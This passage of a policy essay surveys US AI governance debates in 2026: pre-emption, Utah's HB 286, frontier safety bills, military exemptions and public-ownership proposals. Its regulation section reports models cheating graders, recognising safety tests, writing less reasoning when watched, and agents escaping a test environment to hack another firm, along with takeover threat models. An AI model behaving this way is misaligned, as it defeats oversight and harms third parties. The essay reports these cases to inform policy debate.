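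Libertarians want a smaller state altogether. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the worry about a patchwork, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reported. But libertarians at Cato and elsewhere have also long opposed large military budgets and government favours to industry. By their reasoning, a government that spends billions on AI can change what companies build without passing a law. The Action Plan gives them some cause for concern because it would restrict federal contracts for language models to developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", which officials would have to judge.

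The two groups can ignore their differences when the subject is a state safety bill. That was harder in June 2026, when the Commerce Department temporarily restricted foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company said it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Sacks defended the government and said it was up to Anthropic to act next. In November he warned that a federal AI department would use its power over model approvals to censor. A consistent libertarian would object to both the restrictions and the approval power, and might add that published rules would at least have told Anthropic what to expect.

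### The attempts at pre-emption

The policy's main goal in Congress has been pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Cruz led the first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Thierer said in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) that the most common complaint was "you can't preempt something with nothing". The moratorium would have cancelled state protections without providing federal ones.

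That September, Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead", according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. He also introduced the SANDBOX Act, named after the "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies test products with some rules suspended. A later attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence policy law also failed.

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could override conflicting state AI laws by implication. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that neither the President nor an agency can abolish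 a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Even some who support overriding state laws agree that the power belongs to Congress.

The March 2026 framework finally proposed a replacement for the state laws, a "minimally burdensome national standard" to be set by Congress, with protections for children and for household electricity bills. States would not be able to regulate AI development at all, but they could still enforce their general laws, decide where data centres go and choose how their own agencies use AI.

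To get votes, supporters have had to offer more. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would stop states from regulating development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan announced a revision that would leave stricter state laws in force. Companies would then have to follow a federal law as well as many of the differing state laws they wanted to remove.

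Cruz has also changed his position. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reported that before the election he was negotiating with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. Supporters of pre-emption might have got a better deal in 2025 if they had offered modest federal rules from the start.

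### Utah's "unfixable" bill

The administration also fought state bills one at a time, including in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The text of the revised bill is in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Its main duties applied to developers that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. These companies would have had to:

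- publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property in a single incident;
- publish and follow a child protection plan for any chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model, and say how far outsiders had taken part;
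- report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to the police or another safety agency within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger;
- send the state office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they used internally.

The Utah bill would have allowed fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It would have protected employees who reported dangers and let companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they published. The state would have had no power to approve or block a model.

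On 12 February the White House sent the leader of Utah's Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" that went against its AI agenda. The memo gave no further reasons. White House officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without suggesting any changes that would satisfy them, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER (2026) asked.

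The bill had passed a House committee without opposition. Days after the memo, the House majority leader had it set aside on the floor, and it never got a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

Most arguments for market-led development apply only weakly to HB 286. The bill exempted small companies from its main duties, required no approval before release, and closely resembled a law California had already passed, so it would have added little to the patchwork of state laws. Part of it covered child protection, which Trump's December order had specifically left to the states. A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not comment on the memo.

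The White House could have made a better case against the bill. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) put the bill's cost to the state at an estimated $208,000 a year. That would pay for perhaps two people, who would have received regular reports on the dangers of some of the world's most advanced unreleased systems. They would probably have struggled to judge the reports, and their office would have given foreign spies another target. Thierer's point about states' lack of expertise supports sending the reports to a federal office instead, which the administration could have proposed.

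The framework the White House published five weeks later helps explain the word "unfixable". If states should never regulate AI development, no amendment could have saved the main part of the bill.

Despite the quarrel, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

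## The case for binding regulation

Supporters of market-led policy want society to try a new technology, notice the harm and correct it. Most researchers who want binding regulation accept this approach for ordinary software but reject it for frontier models, because they think the first serious mistake could be impossible to correct.

Some of these researchers helped create the technology. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made ChatGPT possible. He later headed safety at CAISI, the US government's model-testing office. Dario Amodei accepts much of their argument, although he runs Anthropic, one of the companies the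 rules would bind.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can yet verify that a very capable model will do what its developer intends.
2. A failure could be irreversible.
3. The developer would bear only part of the loss.
4. Competition punishes any company that slows down alone.
5. The same rules therefore have to bind every developer.

Refuting any one of the premises would seriously weaken the case for binding regulation. If failures were reversible, for instance, courts and customers could punish them afterwards. If a company could slow down without losing its business, it would not need a law to make its rivals slow down too.

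### Whether anyone can check a model

Developers train a model by setting it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting it to score higher, rather than by writing its goals into it line by line. Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that Christiano argued in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that this process produces models that want high scores. A model can score well by doing the task, by cheating or by fooling whoever marks it. When developers penalise cheating, the model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly.

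Testing a finished model doesn't prove that it is safe, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised safety tests about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

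Few critics deny this premise. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, conceded early in 2026 that the country relied on "faith in the frontier labs" for automated AI research to go well. But in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he opposed safety standards for the time being because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones.

Recent bills try to avoid Ball's objection by leaving the design of the tests to specialists. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the main bipartisan bill in the House, the government would license outside evaluators who propose their own methods. Applicants would have to explain how those methods will keep up with the technology, and an evaluator whose methods became obsolete would lose its licence.

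A harder objection is that if nobody can verify that a model is safe, a licensed evaluator can't either. An evaluator can check that a company guards its model weights, runs the tests it promised and reports what goes wrong. But the FRONTIER Act would also have evaluators judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment requires at least a rough probability of catastrophe, and Christiano says nobody has a quantitative model that could produce one.

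The researchers' best answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton, Russell and colleagues called for developers to show that their plans keep risks acceptable, and for governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems or halt it. This position is consistent, but it commits them to much more than disclosure, because developers would have to hold a model back until there was evidence that it was safe.

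### Whether a failure would be permanent

Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He told his audience there was a "high risk" of this within three years. He would put the chance at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the chance is much lower because he does not expect them to go that fast.

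In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and called both figures personal judgements, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams. The estimates are signs of how worried two well-informed people are, not measurements, so nobody should read much into the exact figures. They also refer to different events, since people could survive a loss of control.

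Even a 1% chance of a permanent catastrophe would justify expensive precautions, so the researchers do not need to show that one is likely. But this reasoning can justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable disaster, so they do need evidence that the danger is real.

Supporters of binding regulation point to a security test in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Christiano told reporters that similar behaviour in much more powerful systems might cause "irreversible harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network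 of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

A botnet would be a disaster, but people could probably repair the damage. The step from a botnet to a permanent takeover is the most speculative part of the case. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, a takeover would require agents to treat humans as obstacles to overcome and to want to seize control, and the July agents did neither. Nobody has shown that models will develop either trait. The researchers would answer that nobody can show they won't, which brings the argument back to the lack of verification.

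Critics deny this premise more often than any other. In September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", as quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. Rapid progress in 2026, especially in mathematics, has made that harder to believe. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said on social media that there was no risk of superintelligence and that the real danger was the "technofascists" who would use AI, Common Dreams reported. She may be right about that danger even if she is wrong about superintelligence. If a government used a perfectly obedient model to watch its citizens, that would also be a reason for binding rules, but they would be different rules and would have to apply to the government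 itself.

### Who pays, and who slows down first

Suppose that a company worth $200 billion can earn $5 billion by releasing a model, and that the release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company cannot lose more than the $200 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. It therefore has an expected gain of $3 billion from releasing the model, while everyone else bears the other $98 billion of expected damage. The figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever the possible damage far exceeds the company's value.

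The threat of lawsuits, on which David Sacks relies, does not close this gap. In passages quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants to keep full liability and add regulation, because he thinks neither is enough alone.

Competition makes the problem worse. A company that holds back a model for safety reasons gives its rivals time to win its customers, investors and best researchers. Companies sometimes accept this risk, as OpenAI did when it paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security. But Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

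Sacks argues that a worried company is free to slow down, but the world may be no safer if a less careful rival then takes the lead. The researchers therefore want a rule for everyone, not just better behaviour from the companies already worried.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a coordinated slowdown would also be regulatory capture. This charge is strong against a private agreement among developers, which might also break antitrust law, but weaker against a public law that exempts small firms. Such a law could still discourage investors from backing new competitors.

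Some people who want regulation distrust Amodei as much as his opponents do. The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf concludes that somebody other than Amodei should decide the pace. That seems right, and it supports a law more than leaving things alone.

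### What the open letters asked for

In October 2025 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and thousands of others signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Scientific consensus alone would therefore not be enough to lift the ban.

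In July 2026, employees of frontier companies made a much more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. A day after publication it had 1,224 signers, according to Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

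Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described the letter as a call to slow down. The signers asked only for the ability to do so, and the letter does not mention binding rules. One signer, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government became involved. The letter is therefore weak evidence that people inside the companies agree on a law. It strongly supports the premise about competition, because they wrote that they were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

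In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called in June 2026 for regulation modelled on aviation rules, with compulsory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. He explained that he had earlier preferred disclosure rules because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and laws written too early could have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks.

In September Amodei added that companies should slow down. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He thought they could learn more from current models, so an extra year or two would now be useful. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and that democratic countries agree on limits and then try to reach an understanding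 with China.

Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons were partly that authoritarian states might get ahead and partly that he believes companies can build AI safely. Zvi complained that he did not explain this belief. Amodei and the signers of the 2025 statement disagree mainly about whether companies can build AI safely. Testing and a slower pace may be enough if careful engineering can make the risk very small, but if nobody yet knows how to build the most capable systems safely, only a ban on them would be enough.

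### From disclosure to a ban

The laws and bills range roughly from mild to severe. Like Utah's HB 286, several set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

| Remedy | Law or bill | When it applies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | California's SB 53 | Main duties start at 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million of annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
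| Disclosure and faster incident reports | New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, which must report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Audits and emergency orders | FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger spenders; orders require an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House in July 2026; under revision |
| Access before release | AI Safety Board bill | 45 days before a model's release | Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on 29 September 2026 |
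| Suspension by a court | Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent danger of a catastrophe | A company proposal |
| Ban | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems that meet its definition of superintelligence | Introduced in both chambers in September 2026 |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents on the same deadlines as HB 286, normally 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum level of safety for models, and a company can treat its published framework as a formality. According to Zvi, Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it takes more seriously. If a company with Anthropic's reputation does this, regulators should not expect more from other developers.

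The FRONTIER Act would add outside checks. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million of revenue would need an annual audit. One with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue would also need a licensed evaluator, who could see its unredacted records at any time. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Because the thresholds depend mainly on spending, they would cover a heavily funded start-up with few sales, which SB 53's main duties would not.

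The Commerce Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. In return, no other federal official could restrict a company's frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

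*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, points out that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, but the Secretary could act only against an imminent catastrophe. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

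The text has two other weaknesses. Officials could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so dangerous models could fall below it as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Developers would also have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and complete their first audits. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, those duties would begin in early 2028, after the period in which Amodei fears a destructive botnet. The emergency powers could presumably start sooner.

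Anthropic's draft, which Politico obtained in October, would also not require a licence to build or release a model. Officials could block a release only over dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control, and they would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Business Today. The draft is therefore gentler on companies than the FRONTIER Act, although both can lead to a suspension. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from political favouritism, but a judge needs time and evidence, and officials would have little of either if a model were already spreading across the internet.

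The draft is milder in some ways than Anthropic's June proposal. In June, Amodei also wanted tests for automated AI research, which is not among the draft's reported grounds for suspension. Anthropic's framework would have rated evaluators and assigned them to companies so that no company could choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The draft would let companies pay their evaluators directly if the fee did not depend on the result. Accountants work on similar terms, and they have sometimes been reluctant to challenge their clients.

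Two other proposals fall between audits and a ban. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. After certain catastrophic incidents, the Homeland Security Secretary could order them to use it. The risk of disrupting critical infrastructure is one factor to weigh in a shutdown. In the Senate, Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have discussed a duty of care, which would require companies to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), they had not agreed on who would run the safety tests.

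The most severe proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place. Its definition of superintelligence includes the abilities to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If any one of these abilities were enough, the ban would cover models that people use every day, because existing models already speed up AI research and have broken into other companies' systems. If all of them were required, developers might not discover that they had built a prohibited system until it kept running despite an attempt to shut it down.

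### What the new Congress could pass

All the federal bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. This is plausible, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley have already sponsored AI safety bills.

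Overriding a veto is much harder. It takes two-thirds of both chambers, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including nearly 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules for AI even if they slow development. But those polled have not agreed to any particular bill, and few Republicans in Congress will defy Trump over a poll. Wiblin suggests attaching popular measures, such as compulsory incident reports, to bills that the President needs.

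The FRONTIER Act still looks like the most likely starting point for a compromise. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues reported that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the start of December. A ban has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump is president.

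### Companies' own use, and the military exemption

Many safety rules apply when a company releases a model. But a developer can use a model for months before anyone outside sees it, and the automated research that worries Christiano and Amodei happens during that period. SB 53 regulates internal use lightly, requiring regular summaries of the catastrophic risks it poses. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring a company's framework to cover the decision to use a model internally, and the Commerce Secretary could order the company to stop that use. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model's "release or deployment", according to Business Today, which may not cover internal use.

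Military use is the larger gap. The European Union's AI Act is the strictest general AI law in any large market, and places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. But it does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. European governments insisted on this exemption because the EU treaties leave national security to each country. The French company Mistral therefore must follow the Act when it sells a general-purpose model to the public, but a system it builds only for the French armed forces is exempt.

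The American texts contain a less obvious exemption. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk does not include a risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". SB 53 has the same exclusion, and it also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Neither text exempts the developer or the model as a whole, so a company that sells one model to the public and the Pentagon would still have to publish a framework, hire an auditor and report incidents. However, it would not have to assess the risks of the Pentagon's lawful use of the model.

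Suppose a model misreads an image and an air strike kills 60 civilians. The strike may still be lawful if the officers took the precautions that the laws of war require. It would then fall outside the safety bill's definition of a catastrophe, although the same number of deaths from a civilian system could fall within it. The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 also allow "lawful operational use", so neither the contracts nor the bill would guard against a lawful strike like this one.

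The FRONTIER Act might still cover a military model that escaped its operators' control, because an escape is not an activity of the government. But the Commerce Secretary's orders would go to developers. If the Pentagon already had a copy of the model on a classified network, an order to the company would probably not switch it off. A model that the Pentagon trained itself would probably fall outside the bill entirely, because the bill's duties apply to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce".

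Governments have serious reasons for an exemption. An enemy could use published test results to defeat a system, and few generals would accept a Commerce official suspending one during a war. Armed forces also have their own weapons reviews and chains of command. But these internal controls can replace outside rules only if they are strict, and in the United States they are under pressure. In June 2026 Trump replaced a Biden-era directive on AI in national security, which had centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards, with a memorandum that orders faster adoption. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

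The safety researchers' premises do not depend on who the customer is. A model that nobody can verify does not become easier to verify on a classified network, where fewer people can examine it and developers may have trained it to refuse fewer requests. To protect secrets, Congress could require that evaluators with security clearance do the work and that their findings stay classified, without giving the Commerce Department any say over military operations. Amodei's June essay proposes that fully autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders, but it does so in a separate chapter on civil liberties. His proposal for testing frontier models does not include such weapons in its list of dangers.

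## The case for state direction or ownership

Under binding regulation, private companies would keep control of frontier models while officials checked their work from outside. Supporters of state-led development think this is not enough for a technology that could decide a war or transform the economy. They agree on little else. Some want to beat China, some want to take power away from billionaires, and others want countries to stop racing and build the technology together.

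### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at least as good as people at almost all mental work. He expected the government to bring the leading developers and cloud companies into a consortium, and the core researchers, perhaps a few hundred people, to move to a secure site. The sceptical newsletter essay *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* describes the consortium as government-run but voluntary.

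His best argument is that a government project could better protect a model's weights from theft. A spy who copies the weights gets the result of years of work and billions of dollars at once. Companies could protect them much better than they do, but strict security slows research, and few want to slow down alone. A government project could vet its staff, isolate its computers and use what the intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers.

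The same reasoning applies to safety. A single project with a year's lead over China could spend several months of it on testing, without the commercial pressure that worries the safety researchers. Aschenbrenner also thinks it is reckless to leave so much power with a chief executive when the government has courts, elections and a tested chain of command.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Dean Ball's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*). MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies, rather than the secret government laboratory that the name suggested. It stressed partnership with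 business but gave no investment strategy, according to Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

Two commissioners were still discussing the plan in a February 2025 interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI*. Since then the commission has said less about it in public. Its November 2025 recommendation on the AI race was in a classified annex, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, so outsiders can't tell whether it still wants a national project.

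The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's March 2026 paper on open models repeated the Commission's definition of AGI but addressed a different danger, which is that China can collect valuable industrial data by using open models in its factories, even if the United States keeps it from training the largest models. This complicates the case for the 2024 plan, because a country could reach AGI first and still fall behind in putting AI to use.

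### How well the Manhattan Project comparison holds up

The original Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. The table compares it with frontier AI, using the $740 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet could spend on buildings and equipment in 2026 and US output of roughly $32 trillion.

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost as a share of one year's US output | 0.8% | 2.3%, for this year alone |
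| Peak year | About 0.4% | Possibly still to come |
| Who pays | The US government | Mostly private companies and investors |
| Who uses the product | One customer, in secret | More than a billion people |
| Who employs the experts | Universities and companies under government contract | Mostly the developers |

A project as large relative to the economy as the Manhattan Project would cost about $270 billion today, and the four companies are spending nearly three times that in a single year. Even if only half of their spending is for AI in the United States, that half is still about three times the share of output that the Manhattan Project took in its most expensive year.

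Frontier AI therefore does not need a national project to raise money. In 1942 only the government would pay to develop an atomic bomb, because it was the only possible buyer. Investors fund frontier models because they expect a huge number of customers. If the government took over the work and kept the results secret, it would lose those customers and have to replace the investors' money. The four companies' spending is about half of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that Hegseth wants, and Congress has not yet funded even the Pentagon's $46 billion plan for its own AI computing.

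Aschenbrenner could reply that the project would build on the commercial industry and do only the most dangerous work in secret. That is more realistic, but companies would still be racing to build everything just below that level of danger.

The Manhattan Project also relied on employers outside the federal government more than people often assume. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California formally employed the scientists at Los Alamos. Those scientists joined during a world war, and no rival laboratory was offering them large sums to leave.

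A government could quickly take over a frontier developer's offices, but the researchers could resign. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), jhallard, a former technical worker at one of these companies, accepts that a determined government could change any law in its way, but warns that such organisations are far more temperamental than steel foundries. Many of the researchers are also foreign citizens, who generally can't get an American security clearance. The Manhattan Project managed to use foreigners, including Enrico Fermi, an Italian citizen until 1944. However, its fences and military censors did not stop one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, from giving the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. A national AI project is supposed to prevent this kind of theft.

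### Half the shares, or all of them

Senator Bernie Sanders wants public ownership for different reasons. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that developers trained their models on books, songs, computer code and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without asking or paying them. He says the public should therefore share the profits, as Alaskans share the income from their state's oil. He also wants the public to have a say in what the companies do, through votes and board seats.

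On 18 June 2026, he introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a national fund. A company could pay by issuing as many new shares as it already had, which would halve each existing investor's stake. According to Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax would apply once a company's annual AI sales reached $200 million, and firms with other businesses would have to split off their AI work. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The President would choose them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation.

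The fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 each. But frontier developers pay small dividends or none, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to make these payments. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, the public would lose half of its stake and half of its votes in about 14 years.

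The $7 trillion figure is also uncertain. It implies that the companies covered are worth $14 trillion, and OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion is only 6% of that. Much of the rest presumably comes from AI businesses inside larger firms, which nobody has priced separately. A fund that owned half the shares would also bear half of any fall in their value, although Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. A better argument for the plan is that taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares.

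A start-up that crossed the $200 million threshold would lose half its equity at once, so its founders would have good reason to stay small, move abroad or sell to a company that had already paid the tax. A higher threshold, or a tax that rose gradually, would weaken these incentives.

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a libertarian reply, rejects the idea that past influence creates a right to half a company. It argues that everyone builds on earlier work, and that a book's author has no right to the profits readers make from what they learned. This is a fair answer to that idea, but a weaker answer to the claim about democracy, which would stand even if the developers had paid for all the text they used.

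The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that its owners should not be allowed to keep. He points out that some of the people building it think it could kill everyone, and that the public cannot see inside the companies to judge whether that is true or just marketing. After some readers read the column as a bailout plan, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing.

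Ackerman's best point is that an owner can open any file, while a regulator sees only what the law entitles it to see. His legal plan is much weaker, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. France paid shareholders heavily for its nationalisations in the 1980s. At recent valuations, buying OpenAI alone could cost more than half of a $1.5 trillion defence budget.

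Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier share Bernie Sanders's aims but expect public ownership of AI companies to work against those aims. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government with trillions of dollars in AI shares would want the shares to rise, and so would be tempted to weaken safety rules, tolerate monopolies and push AI into places where it does not belong. They think Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy in the same way. They propose taxing the industry instead and spending public money on a separate public model. Switzerland has built such a model, Apertus, on public supercomputers. It is more open than the commercial models but much less capable.

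The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, is a precedent for a public competitor. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* recounts how Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for a government dam on the Tennessee River and later put the river's power under public control. The authority could sell electricity as good as anyone else's, but a public AI model far behind the frontier puts little pressure on the leading companies.

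### A laboratory shared by several countries

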